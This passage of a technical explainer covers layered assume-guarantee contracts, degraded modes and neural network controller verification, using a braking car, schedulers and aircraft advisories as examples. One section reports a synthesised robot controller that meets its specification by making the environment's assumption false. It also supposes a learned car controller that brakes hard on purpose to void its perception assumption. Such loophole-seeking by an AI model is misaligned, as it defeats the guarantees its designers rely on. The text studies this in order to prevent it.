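Even this layer relies on the second band's assumption that the motor stops once the power is off. If the switch sticks in the "on" position, the motor keeps running whatever the program does. The rely condition "true" therefore removes all of the minute band's explicit assumptions, but the promise still depends on the hardware that carries out the controller's commands.

### Layers for jobs that take too long

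Jones and Burns applied the same procedure to schedulers, which choose the job a processor works on next. Each job has a deadline and an estimate of the longest processing time it could need. In the normal layer, the scheduler relies on every job staying within its estimate and guarantees that every job finishes by its deadline. A scheduler could shut down as soon as one job overran its estimate by a microsecond and still meet this specification.

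A simple weaker promise is that every job that has stayed within its estimate meets its deadline. If e is the processing time a job has used, C the estimate of that time, t the current time and d the deadline, each active job must satisfy e ≤ C ⇒ t ≤ d. The normal promise, t ≤ d for every active job, implies this one. The scheduler still has to stop an overrunning job from taking time that other jobs need, for example by removing the overrunning job.

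A more useful layer distinguishes jobs by their importance. Each high-criticality job has an optimistic estimate of its running time and a longer, more cautious one. While all jobs stay within their optimistic estimates, all of them must meet their deadlines. If a high-criticality job exceeds its optimistic estimate, the scheduler switches to a fault-tolerant mode, where it uses the cautious estimates and only has to meet the deadlines of high-criticality jobs. It can return to normal mode when no jobs are left to run.

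The mode must change early enough, because if the scheduler noticed the problem just before an important job's deadline, less important jobs might already have used the time that job needed. Planners therefore give each high-criticality job an artificially early deadline in normal mode and extend it when the mode changes. Burns and Jones (2022), in *An Approach to Formally Specifying the Behaviour of Mixed-Criticality Systems*, identify the corresponding proof, which must show that the guarantees of the mode the system is leaving ensure whatever the degraded mode needs at its start.

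Jones and Burns require an implementation to meet all the layers of its specification, so the scheduler may not drop less important jobs while the optimistic assumption still holds. This rule works only if the layers' promises are compatible, and those in the railway example are not.

In the car, the network that estimates the distance is a job like any other. If it takes too long, the braking rule receives the distance estimate late or not at all.

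### The braking car on a wet road

Five rely conditions support the braking rule, and the one about the brakes is easy to challenge. Suppose that on a wet road the brakes decelerate the car at 5 m/s² or more. The weakened condition is then v² − v′² ≥ 10 · (d − d′), and the normal condition implies it.

The braking rule and its threshold of 28 m stay the same. The car may now hit the obstacle, but its impact speed is still limited because v² − 10d never exceeds 150.

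- While the brakes are off, d is more than 25 and v is at most 20, so v² − 10d is less than 400 − 250 = 150.
- While the brakes are on, v² falls by at least 10 for every metre that the car travels, and 10d falls by exactly 10. The difference between them cannot grow.

At impact, d is zero, so v² is at most 150 and the car hits the obstacle at no more than about 12.2 m/s. By the same argument, on a road surface that allows a deceleration of b, v² at impact is at most 400 − 50b. This limits the impact speed to 10 m/s when b is 6 m/s² and to zero when b is 8 m/s². One program satisfies both the normal layer and the wet-road layer, and the car doesn't have to detect that the road is wet.

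The engineer could avoid the impact altogether by capping the speed. With b = 5, T = 0.1 and e = 1, the threshold v²/(2b) + vT + e stays within 28 m for speeds up to 15.9 m/s. The precondition changes slightly, because the car needs almost 25.3 m to stop at that speed and the obstacle must come into view farther away than that.

This layer assumes less about the brakes than the normal layer but more about the speed. The engine and the driver lie outside the system boundary, so the speed cap is an additional rely condition unless the engineer widens the boundary to include a speed limiter. The cap must also take effect before the car needs to brake. If the car detects weak brakes at 20 m/s, it may have only 25 m left to stop when it needs 40 m. The dry-road layer does not guarantee the starting conditions that the speed-capped layer needs, so switching layers then could not prevent the collision.

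The engineer could instead leave the speed at 20 m/s and raise the threshold to 40 + 2 + 1 = 43 m. The car would then brake 15 m earlier on dry roads too, and the obstacle would have to be visible from more than 40 m away.

### Lost images

The camera condition, s ≤ 0.1, assumes that no image goes missing. If the injector deletes up to three consecutive images, up to 0.4 s can pass between estimates, so a car at 20 m/s can travel 8 m between them instead of 2 m. The threshold then rises to 25 + 8 + 1 = 34 m.

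The earlier proof still works, except that the latest estimate may now be up to 9 m too long instead of 3 m. If images go missing after braking has begun, the last estimate stays at or below 34 m and the brakes stay on.

Burns and Jones call a system robust if it tolerates a fault with no loss of service, and resilient if it provides a degraded but acceptable service. The higher threshold makes the car robust to three lost images, whereas the wet-road layer with the 12.2 m/s limit makes it at best resilient. The drawback of the higher threshold is that the car stops farther from the obstacle even when nothing goes wrong. If every image arrives and the brakes deliver exactly 8 m/s², the car now stops between 6 and 10 m before the obstacle, compared with at most 4 m under the old threshold.

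The new threshold also covers up to three duplicates of the latest image. If the network receives the same image again, it returns the same estimate, and the braking rule repeats its last command, as it would if no image had arrived. A fabricated estimate is more dangerous because it can release the brakes in the middle of a stop.

Rain could weaken the brakes and interrupt the camera's images on the same journey. Burns and colleagues warn that one fault may break several rely conditions, so an engineer must also consider combinations of weakened conditions. The table gives the highest possible impact speed for each combination, assuming the obstacle comes into view well before the car reaches either threshold.

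| Brakes | Consecutive images lost | Threshold 28 m | Threshold 34 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 m/s² | None | No impact | No impact |
| At least 8 m/s² | Up to 3 | 9.8 m/s | No impact |
| At least 5 m/s² | None | 12.2 m/s | 9.5 m/s |
| At least 5 m/s² | Up to 3 | 14.5 m/s | 12.2 m/s |

If each of the five rely conditions has one weakened version, there are 32 combinations. The engineer does not need a separate layer for each, since a guarantee proved for weak brakes and lost images together also holds when only one of these faults occurs. But that guarantee may be weaker than what the car could achieve with a single fault. At a threshold of 34 m, the combined layer permits an impact at 12.2 m/s, although a car with good brakes and three lost images would not hit the obstacle.

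The car can also have a layer with the rely condition "true", like the one that protects the gate's motor. This layer guarantees that the program commands braking whenever the latest estimate is 34 m or less, or more than 0.4 s have passed since the last estimate arrived. The program can meet this guarantee using only its own variables and the computer's clock, however poor the estimates are and whatever the brakes do. The guarantee covers only the command, so it does not limit the impact speed. But if the other normal conditions hold, the time limit keeps the car safe even when the camera fails completely, because the true distance is still at least 25 m when the brakes come on.

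## Choosing a contract language, and what happens when an assumption breaks

The braking specification so far relates each state to the next. This suits a program that reacts to each new estimate, but it cannot require the car to drive on eventually once the road is clear, or measure how narrowly the car avoided a collision. Other notations can do one or the other. In each of them, a contract still guarantees behaviour only under an assumption, so changing the notation does not determine what the controller must do when the assumption is false.

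### One clause in five notations

| Notation | What a formula describes | A clause for the braking car | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely-guarantee relations | One step | m ≤ 28 ⇒ brake′ = on | Theorem provers |
| Assume-guarantee contract (A, G) | Whole traces | A: every new estimate is within 1 m of d. G: d > 0 throughout | Pacti, OCRA, AGREE |
| GR(1) | Infinite traces, in a restricted temporal logic | □(near → ○brake) | Synthesis tools such as slugs |
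| Signal temporal logic | Signals over real time | □[0,10] (d > 0) | Monitors and testing tools |
| Differential dynamic logic | Programs combined with differential equations | d > v²/16 → [d′ = −v, v′ = −8 & v ≥ 0] d > 0 | The prover KeYmaera X |

In the temporal logics, □ means "at every moment", ◇ means "at some later moment" and ○ means "at the next step".

Rely-guarantee relations stay closest to program code, and a tool can check them one step at a time. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) take a similar approach to systems written in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its state transitions. They look for an inductive invariant, a formula that is true at the start, remains true after every step and implies safety. In the braking proof, the inductive invariant was d > v²/16. Dardik and Kang give each component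 a contract and a smaller invariant, and the conjunction of the smaller invariants is an invariant of the whole system. With some human help, they found an invariant for a MongoDB database protocol that they say is beyond existing automatic methods.

A GR(1) ("generalized reactivity of rank 1") specification is an implication with the same three kinds of clause on each side: conditions on the start, conditions that always hold (□), and conditions that hold again and again (□◇). The last kind can express properties that step relations cannot. For example, □◇clear → □◇moving says that if the road keeps becoming clear, the car keeps moving. A synthesis tool can generate the controller from such a formula by treating the task as a game against the environment. Synthesis time grows at most with the square of the number of states, which makes GR(1) synthesis far faster than synthesis from full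 temporal logic. Standard tools need finitely many states, so the signal "near" in the table replaces the comparison m ≤ 28.

Signal temporal logic uses the numerical values of signals and puts real-time bounds on its operators. Besides being true or false, a formula has a margin, which is positive when the signal satisfies it and negative when it does not. For □[0,10] (d > 0), the margin is the smallest distance during the first ten seconds, which is one centimetre in the worst case under the normal assumptions. The engineer has to choose the formula with the margin in mind. In a collision the distance stops falling at zero, so the margin of d > 0 is zero whether the car hits the obstacle at 1 m/s or at 15 m/s. The formula d > v²/16 has the margin d − v²/16, which is −v²/16 at impact and therefore measures how bad the collision is.

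In differential dynamic logic, primes stand for rates of change, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The clause in the table means that a car with enough room, braking at exactly 8 m/s², never reaches the obstacle. It covers every instant between two camera frames and doesn't depend on a choice of time step. Mitsch and colleagues' robot proofs use this logic, and later work extends it to controllers that contain a neural network.

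No single notation describes the whole car well. Differential dynamic logic suits the car's motion, step relations suit the braking program, and signal temporal logic suits road tests. Contracts on whole traces are the most useful for joining the parts, because they don't prescribe a language for A and G.

### Implementation, refinement and composition

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) defines the basic relations for a contract (A, G) with assumption A and guarantee G. A component implements the contract if all its traces satisfy A ⇒ G, and an environment is valid for the contract if it satisfies A. Contract C refines contract D if every valid environment for D is also valid for C and every implementation of C also implements D. For example, if a network's contract guarantees an error of at most 1 m in daylight, a contract that guarantees at most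 0.5 m in daylight and at dusk refines it.

Composition combines the contracts of two connected components:

- Assumption: (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ (A₁ ∧ ¬G₁) ∨ (A₂ ∧ ¬G₂)
- Guarantee: (G₁ ∨ ¬A₁) ∧ (G₂ ∨ ¬A₂)

The guarantee is that both components satisfy their contracts. The assumption is weaker than A₁ ∧ A₂ because it also admits traces on which a component's assumption holds but its guarantee fails. Correct components never produce such traces, so admitting them is harmless.

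For the car, four statements about a whole approach to the obstacle are enough:

- L: there is daylight and clear air.
- E: every new estimate is within 1 m of the true distance.
- R: the starting distance and the other four rely conditions are as specified.
- S: the car does not hit the obstacle.

The perception contract is (L, E), and the braking contract is (E ∧ R, S). Putting them into the formula gives the assumption (L ∧ E ∧ R) ∨ (L ∧ ¬E) ∨ (E ∧ R ∧ ¬S) and the guarantee (E ∨ ¬L) ∧ (S ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬R). The assumption still includes the estimation error, which is internal to the car. But L ∧ R implies this assumption, through the first bracket if E is true and the second if E is false. Under L ∧ R, the guarantee yields E from L and then S from E and R. The composed contract therefore refines (L ∧ R, S), which guarantees no collision in daylight and clear air as long as the brakes and the other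 parts work.

Suppose the network's developers can promise only 1.5 m. An approach with an error of 1.2 m then satisfies none of the three brackets, because the network meets its contract but the error exceeds what the braking rule assumes. No statement about weather and brakes rules out such approaches, so the only assumption that works without mentioning the error is "false", which no environment satisfies. The calculation exposes this mismatch before anyone drives the car, and raising the braking threshold from 28 m to 28.5 m would repair it.

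The algebra can also derive the contract for a missing component from the contracts for the whole system and the existing part, using an operation called the quotient. If the whole system must satisfy (L ∧ R, S) and the braking rule is fixed, the quotient's guarantee simplifies to E ∨ ¬(L ∧ R), so the network must stay within 1 m whenever L and R hold. The quotient formalises the subtraction that Burns and colleagues use to describe how a controller is derived.

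Real contracts have many internal variables, and a program has to eliminate them. Narter and colleagues added this step for GR(1) contracts to Pacti, a tool that could previously compute only contracts with no notion of time. Pacti computes contracts, whereas OCRA and AGREE check contracts that a designer supplies. Narter and colleagues use the example of an emergency-braking supervisor that treats an obstacle within 10 m as urgent and one within 15 m as a warning. Exact elimination can produce a formula that GR(1) cannot express, so the procedure sometimes returns a stronger assumption or a weaker guarantee than necessary. Running time is also a limit. In one family of tests with true-or-false variables, finding an assumption took 0.06 seconds when the tool had to eliminate two variables, 27 seconds for six and more than ten minutes for eight.

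L is the least precise of the four statements. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want the contract of a learned perception component to state its assumptions about sensor quality, environmental conditions, delays and distribution shift. They also want the component to report "unknown" or "degraded" when these assumptions fail. A braking rule could use such a report to trigger precautionary braking, provided the network's software detects the failure.

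### When each component assumes the other's guarantee

In the composition above, the dependence runs in one direction, from the weather to the estimate to the brakes, but it can also be circular. Suppose motion blur means that the network's estimates are accurate to within 1 m only at speeds up to 20 m/s, and a speed limiter holds the car to 20 m/s only while the estimates are within 1 m. Each component then guarantees what the other assumes. *A Logical View of Composition* points out that inferring from this that both guarantees hold unconditionally is circular and not sound in general.

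*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two small processes to show when guarantees that depend on each other ensure the intended behaviour and when they don't. One process repeatedly copies d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. Suppose the first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Both guarantees hold, and c and d stay at 0. Now suppose the first guarantees that c eventually becomes 1 if d eventually does, and the second guarantees the reverse. The processes also satisfy these guarantees, but neither variable ever becomes 1.

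"Always 0" is a safety property, so a violation happens at a definite step. The first process to change its variable would break its guarantee while its assumption still held. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, and both processes can fail to fulfil it forever without either breaking its guarantee at any particular step. The car can deadlock in the same way. If the network will recognise the obstacle once the car slows down, and the car will slow down once the network recognises the obstacle, the two contracts are compatible but the car never brakes.

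Even for safety properties, the contract needs careful wording. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) wrote it as "E implies M", where E is the assumption and M the guarantee. This formula is evaluated over the whole trace. If the car hits the obstacle and the camera fails two seconds later, the assumption is false on that trace, so the implication is true and the contract permits the collision. Their later version requires M to remain true at least one step longer than E.

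The extra step makes circular reasoning work. Suppose the speed and the estimates have been within their limits up to some step. Each component's assumption has held so far, so each must meet its guarantee for one more step. Both limits then hold at that step too, and the argument repeats. Without the extra step, both limits could fail at the same instant without either component violating its contract, because each component's assumption would have failed too. The divisor program relied on the same kind of circular reasoning, since P1 and P2 each assumed what the other guaranteed about every step.

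An engineer would like a proof rule to be complete as well as sound, so that it can prove every true property of a combined system. Namjoshi and Trefler, in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, show that several sound circular rules are incomplete, and they give a circular rule that is complete.

### Meeting a contract by breaking its assumption

A contract is vacuously satisfied when it counts as met only because its assumption was false. In the low-sun example, the environment broke the assumption, but a controller can also break it. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises the club's owners a win provided that none of his players gets injured. He can keep his promise by winning the match or by injuring one of his own players shortly before the end.

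Synthesis tools do, in practice, produce controllers that meet their specification by making an assumption false. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe a robot in a maze of six cells that has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that a moving obstacle keeps visiting the other two corners. Both have to pass through the same two middle cells. A sensible robot waits until the obstacle has reached its corner and then goes through. The tool slugs instead produced a controller that makes the robot wait for the obstacle to move up, then drive into the lower left corner and stay there forever. The obstacle can no longer reach one of its goals, so the assumption is false and the robot meets its specification without ever visiting its own corners again.

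The tool was correct, because the implication A ⇒ G is false only when A holds and G does not. A trace on which both fail satisfies it as well as one on which both hold. A learned controller rewarded in training for satisfying such an implication would have the same incentive to make A fail. If hard braking tipped the car's nose down, so that the camera captured mostly road and the estimates left the 1 m bound, the controller could escape its obligations by braking sharply once. Abadi and Lamport's wording does not prevent this, because the controller still meets its guarantee until the assumption has failed.

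### Requiring the controller to leave the assumption intact

Bloem and colleagues examine a partial remedy already built into the usual GR(1) game, which requires the system to satisfy its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment satisfies its safety assumptions. In their example, a system must grant every request at the next step, and it may assume that requests keep coming but that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. Under the plain implication, the system can refuse the first request. No further request is then allowed, so the assumption that requests keep coming fails. The GR(1) requirement forbids this, because the refusal breaks a safety guarantee at a definite step while the safety assumption still holds. If the guarantee says only that a grant must come eventually, no definite step breaks it, and the system can again refuse the first request.

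Majumdar and colleagues close this loophole by requiring non-conflictingness, which means that after every finite stretch of a run, the environment must still have some way to continue that fulfils its liveness assumptions. The robot in the lower left corner violates this requirement as soon as it settles there for good. Their algorithm then produces the robot that waits its turn.

No (A, G) contract can express this requirement, because a contract constrains single traces, and a single trace does not show whether the environment still had a way to continue. That depends on which other runs were possible. Majumdar and colleagues therefore changed the synthesis algorithm rather than the formula. Their algorithm computes four nested fixed points instead of the standard three, but its worst-case time still grows with the square of the number of states.

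Narter and colleagues' braking supervisor shows what the requirement would mean for a car. It assumes that the road ahead keeps becoming clear and guarantees that the car keeps moving. If the car stops 8 m behind a parked van, the urgent condition stays on, the assumption fails, and the car may stay there forever. This is harmless if the van can drive away, and non-conflictingness permits it because the environment can still clear the road. If the obstacle is a wall, the requirement would force the car to stop more than 15 m away or be able to reverse. This problem does not appear in the published contract, which treats the distance as an input and has no equation linking it to the car's motion.

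The perception error bound is harder to protect in this way. To show that the braking rule never pushes the estimates out of bounds, an engineer would need a model of how braking changes the images and how the images change the network's output. Bloem and colleagues mention a condition, which they call rather strong, that would make this proof unnecessary. If the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does, every controller synthesised under it leaves the assumption achievable. For the car, the engineer would instead have to show that the network can keep its error within 1 m under every pattern of braking.

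### Guarantees that weaken with the assumption

A requirement that the controller never cause a violation places no further obligation on it once fog has caused one. The most direct solution is to layer the guarantees, which contracts can express without any new logic. *Contract-Based Design of Embedded Systems Integrating Nominal Behavior and Safety* (Kaiser, Weber and colleagues, 2015) divides a contract into one strong assumption, which must always hold, and several weak assumptions, each with its own guarantee. For the car, the strong assumption would contain the speed limit, the stationary obstacle, the frame rate and the error bound. The guarantee would be "(b ≥ 8 ⇒ no impact) ∧ (b ≥ 5 ⇒ impact at no more than 12.2 m/s)", where b is the deceleration the brakes achieve.

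An engineer has to combine the layers this way, not by what Narter and colleagues call merging, which joins requirements by assuming A₁ ∧ A₂. Brakes that meet the dry-road condition also meet the wet-road one, so merging the two contracts yields one that assumes braking of at least 8 m/s² and loses the promise for wet roads.

Layers also have edges. At 4.9 m/s² neither brake condition holds and the contract promises nothing, although the impact would be barely worse than at 5 m/s². Work on robust GR(1) synthesis softens the edges by measuring how badly the environment has behaved. Bloem and colleagues review two approaches that bear on the car:

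- A k-resilient controller keeps its full guarantees as long as at most k violations of the safety assumptions occur between sufficiently long periods without any. With the 34 m threshold, the braking car tolerates up to three missing images in a row and needs only one delivered image to recover.
- Other methods count the steps at which the assumptions fail and the steps at which the guarantees fail, and look for the controller with the best worst-case ratio between them. A small violation should then cause only a small failure.

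Counting steps suits a system that can recover, such as one that ignores one of two simultaneous requests and then continues as usual. It suits the car badly, because an estimate that is 1.1 m too long and one that is 20 m too long each count as one violation, and the car cannot undo a collision at the next step. Bloem and colleagues add that counting fails for liveness properties, because no step shows that an event will never happen.

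For the car, the size of the error is a better measure. Suppose the estimates can be up to 1 + ε metres too long, exceeding the agreed bound by ε. While the brakes are off, the true distance d is more than 28 − 2 − (1 + ε) = 25 − ε metres. At 20 m/s, d − v²/16 is therefore greater than −ε, and braking cannot reduce it. This quantity is the margin of the signal temporal logic formula d > v²/16. Each centimetre by which the estimates exceed the bound reduces the margin by at most one centimetre.

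The bound on impact speed is less favourable because it scales with the square root of ε. At impact d is zero, so v² is less than 16ε and v is less than 4√ε.

| Excess error ε | Lowest possible margin | Highest possible impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m | −0.01 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.25 m | −0.25 m | 2 m/s |
| 1 m | −1 m | 4 m/s |

The first centimetre of excess adds 0.4 m/s to the impact speed, as much as the last 19 centimetres of the first metre. But the impact energy is proportional to v², and therefore to ε. Whether a guarantee degrades in proportion thus depends on what the engineer measures, and a guarantee about speed would need a different formula from one about energy. The same applies to weak brakes. The earlier limit of 400 − 50b on v² equals 50 · (8 − b), so each m/s² of deceleration below 8 adds at most 50 to the square of the impact speed.

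In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of contract for agents that use a language model to plan a task in text and then carry it out with software tools or a robot. They want separate contracts for the agent's plan, the situation in which it acts and its physical movements. They object that any violation of the assumption voids the guarantee in a classical contract, while a language model's inputs and plans are only ever approximate. In their robust contracts, a violation of up to ε weakens the guarantee at most in proportion. They would treat both drift in the environment and unfamiliar plans from the model as measurable departures from what the designers certified. A robot would still need a monitor to detect when it has left its certified conditions altogether.

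Proportional degradation needs a metric for how far one behaviour lies from another, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that no adequate metric exists for the meaning of plans and instructions. In their running example, a care robot visits several rooms, of which Room 15 is restricted. An instruction to enter Room 15 differs from one to enter Room 12 by a single digit, whereas two very different sentences can describe the same visit. The researchers also say that a theorem linking the size of a violation to the loss of guarantee remains open for such agents. Nor, they say, does anyone yet have a method for inferring from observed violations how far to relax an assumption, or for updating the contracts step by step. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) addresses the related problem of modifying individual assumptions and guarantees in the much simpler language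 of GR(1).

The braking car has the metric that these agents lack, but only from the network's output onwards. Estimation error is measured in metres, and the equations of motion convert it into a margin or an impact speed. The perception contract assumes daylight and clear air, and violations of that assumption have no such scale. Engineers can measure fog density, but they have no equation that converts it into metres of estimation error.

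## Checking a neural network against its part of the specification

The contracts so far state what the network in the car must do, but an engineer still has to check whether a particular trained network does it. How much the engineer can prove depends on the network's input. If the input is a measured state, such as a distance and a speed, a formula can describe every possible input, and a tool can check the network's behaviour on all of them. If the input is a camera image, nobody has a formula for "a picture of an obstacle 27 m away", so part of the evidence has to come from test images.

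### Bounding the output of a network

In the first version of the car, the network chooses the action. It receives the true distance d and the speed v, and returns "brake" or "don't brake".

Each layer of such a network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through an activation function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Open-loop verification checks whether the outputs have a given property for every input in a given set. It does not account for how the outputs affect later inputs.

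*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) divides the tools for this task into propagators and partitioners. A propagator carries a whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer. The simplest kind tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. For example, a tiny network might output ReLU(d − 24) − ReLU(d − 26), with d between 24 and 28. The first term lies between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, so this propagator bounds the output between −2 and 4. The true range is 0 to 2. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on d.

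This bound does not settle whether the property "the output never exceeds 2.5" holds. A partitioner then splits the set of inputs into smaller sets. With one piece from 24 to 26 and four half-metre pieces from 26 to 28, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of at most 2.5 on each piece, which proves the property. This takes five calculations instead of one, and the number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of network inputs.

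Exact answers are also possible for ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Everett reports that exact solvers are often too slow for networks of reasonable size.

### Why errors accumulate over time

A proof that the network brakes at 26 m does not show that this is early enough to avoid a collision. Closed-loop reachability analysis checks this by including the car's motion. The tool starts with a set of initial states, bounds the network's outputs on that set, applies the equations of motion to find every state the car could be in one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains a collision, the car is safe for the number of steps analysed.

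Each step of the analysis adds some over-approximation, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Suppose a network steers a car back towards the centre of its lane, and each command halves the remaining offset. A car that starts within 1 m of the centre is within 0.5 m after one step and within about a millimetre after ten. An analysis that tracks only ranges puts the offset between −1 and 1 m and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5 m, but doesn't track how the correction depends on the offset. It must therefore allow for a correction in the wrong direction, so its bound on the offset grows to 1.5 m after one step and 58 m after ten.

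Everett mentions methods that pessimistically assume the controller might produce its extreme outputs in any state. Better tools preserve some of the link between state and command, which slows the growth of the input set. Even with these tools, approximations of a network become looser as the input set grows, and looser approximations make the next input set larger.

In its worst case, the braking car stops one centimetre from the obstacle, so an analysis that overestimates the car's travel distance by two centimetres reports a collision that cannot happen.

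The result also holds only up to the last step analysed. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (NeurIPS 2024) that the time bounds are typically only seconds long, whereas a cruise control must stay safe however long the trip is.

### A safety proof without a time limit

Their method uses a theorem prover to reason only about the motion and an open-loop verifier to examine only the network's weights. The method has four steps.

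1. Describe a set of permitted actions for each state, called a control envelope, and prove in differential dynamic logic that any controller that stays within it is safe. The proof supplies an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted action preserves.
2. Derive from the envelope a formula that says, for a given state and action, whether the envelope permits the action. A technique called ModelPlex does this automatically and with a proof of correctness.
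3. Combine the two into a property of the network: in every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's action satisfies the formula.
4. Search for an input that violates the property. If a sound verifier shows that none exists, the safety proof for the envelope also applies to the network.

For the car, the envelope always permits braking. It permits leaving the brakes off only if d > v²/16 + v/10, which is the earlier threshold without the allowance for estimation error. This formula requires the engineer to add the assumption that the car does not speed up while the brakes are off. The invariant is d > v²/16, as before. With the brakes off, the car travels at most v/10 metres before the next decision, so the invariant still holds at that point. The earlier proof covers braking.

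The property for the network is then

0 ≤ v ≤ 20 ∧ v²/16 < d ≤ v²/16 + v/10 ⇒ the network brakes.

At 20 m/s the network must brake everywhere between 25 m and 27 m, and at 10 m/s between 6.25 m and 7.25 m. At greater distances any output is allowed, so the network can be trained to make the ride comfortable there. At shorter distances the property sets no requirement, because the car never gets there. If a network fails to brake at 26 m and 20 m/s, the car is 24 m away by the next decision and can hit the obstacle at 4 m/s even if it then brakes.

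Time does not appear in the formula. If the invariant holds at one decision, it holds at the next, and so at every later decision. The verifier examines a single pass through the network, so over-approximation does not accumulate.

If the distance reading can be wrong by up to 1 m, the engineer must state the property for the reading m instead of d. The network must then brake whenever v²/16 − 1 < m ≤ v²/16 + v/10 + 1. At 20 m/s, this covers every reading above 24 m and up to 28 m.

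Standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the term v²/16 makes the boundary of the car's safe region a parabola. Teuber and colleagues' algorithm, Mosaic, encloses each curve between straight segments and divides the inputs into regions, which it passes to a standard verifier. Some of the counterexamples the verifier returns lie between the curve and its enclosure and are not real violations. Around any one input, a ReLU network behaves like a linear function, so Mosaic can replace the network with that function and use an exact solver to check whether the counterexample is real. For a ReLU network and polynomial conditions, the algorithm therefore reports a violation exactly when one exists.

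### Results for aircraft and cruise control

Teuber and colleagues' largest study is of networks for airborne collision avoidance. The networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or refrain from either, so that two aircraft do not come within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advice determines which network is used. An earlier project had proved a safe envelope for this task. The table gives the results for an intruding aircraft in level flight.

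| Previous advice | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
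| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network now advises a descent at that rate. Six seconds later the aircraft are too close. Most of the running time went into listing every unsafe region, and the first counterexample appeared within 1.4 hours in every case. Without the exact check, false counterexamples would have prevented the proof for "do not climb".

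A simple way of splitting the aircraft property into queries for a standard verifier could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, whereas Mosaic needed about 19,000. On a cruise-control task, Mosaic verified networks or listed all their counterexamples in 47 to 300 seconds. In a third study, a network that steered a Zeppelin in wind performed very well on average, but the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, where an unlikely gust could make it fail.

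These results cover every input within the stated ranges, not just a sample. For example, they cover height differences of up to 8,000 feet and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet. They depend on the model of flight and on the assumption that the intruder flies level. When the researchers dropped that assumption, they found counterexamples for the two networks in the table's first rows, even with only a partial search. They also left out the advice "clear of conflict".

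The largest of these networks has 270 ReLU neurons. Other verifiers handle networks with hundreds of thousands, but they check only tiny neighbourhoods around individual inputs. For a network that reads camera images, checking the whole input space is far beyond what verifiers can do.

### When the proved model and the simulator disagree

Highway driving was the 2025 case study of ABZ, a conference on formal methods. Its organisers supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and trained networks. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves the safety of an envelope for a car that follows another in a single lane, then checks networks against the envelope.

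Their model lets the car in front do anything within its physical limits, so the following car must be able to stop in time even if the front car brakes as hard as possible and its own brakes deliver only their guaranteed minimum. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the front car can brake at 8 m/s², and the following car is guaranteed only 5 m/s². Their stopping distances are 25 m and 40 m, so the gap must exceed 15 m plus an allowance for reaction time. The proof allows reaction time and braking force to vary during the trip.

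The networks that came with the case study did not fit the specification. In the specification, the action "brake" slows the car. In the simulator's configuration, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s.

Prebet and colleagues switched to a configuration with direct braking and trained a new network. The verifier took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs. Simulations that started from one input in each region produced 538 crashes with ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. A separate test used 1,000 runs that started from states in which a crash was avoidable. When the front car braked hard and the controlled car's brakes delivered the minimum, the controlled car crashed in 996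 of them.

The researchers attribute this to the training. Cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, the learner's own brakes always work at full strength, and the starting positions seem to cover only a small fraction of those the specification allows. A network trained under these conditions has little chance to learn the behaviour the proof requires.

For a second network, they made surrounding cars begin an emergency stop with 15% probability in each control round, and drew most starting states from the provably safe region. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with emergency braking. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency braking. The counts for the two networks are not comparable, because the second check covered up to five cars instead of two. A thousand runs without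 a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 0.3%, and this bound applies only to starting states like those in the test.

In 181 of the ordinary cases and 40 of the emergency ones, the simulated car crashed even if it braked at once, which the theorem rules out. The simulator calculates motion in discrete time steps, and these crashes disappeared when the steps were made shorter. In almost all of these cases, however, the car still crashed when the network controlled it.

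Prebet and colleagues side with their model because it follows the written specification, but they concede that it will not always be right. The model is easier to compare with a simulator, which is also written down, than with real traffic and brakes. The proof holds for a real car only if the car's brakes and the traffic around it stay within the model's limits.

### Removing the network that reads images

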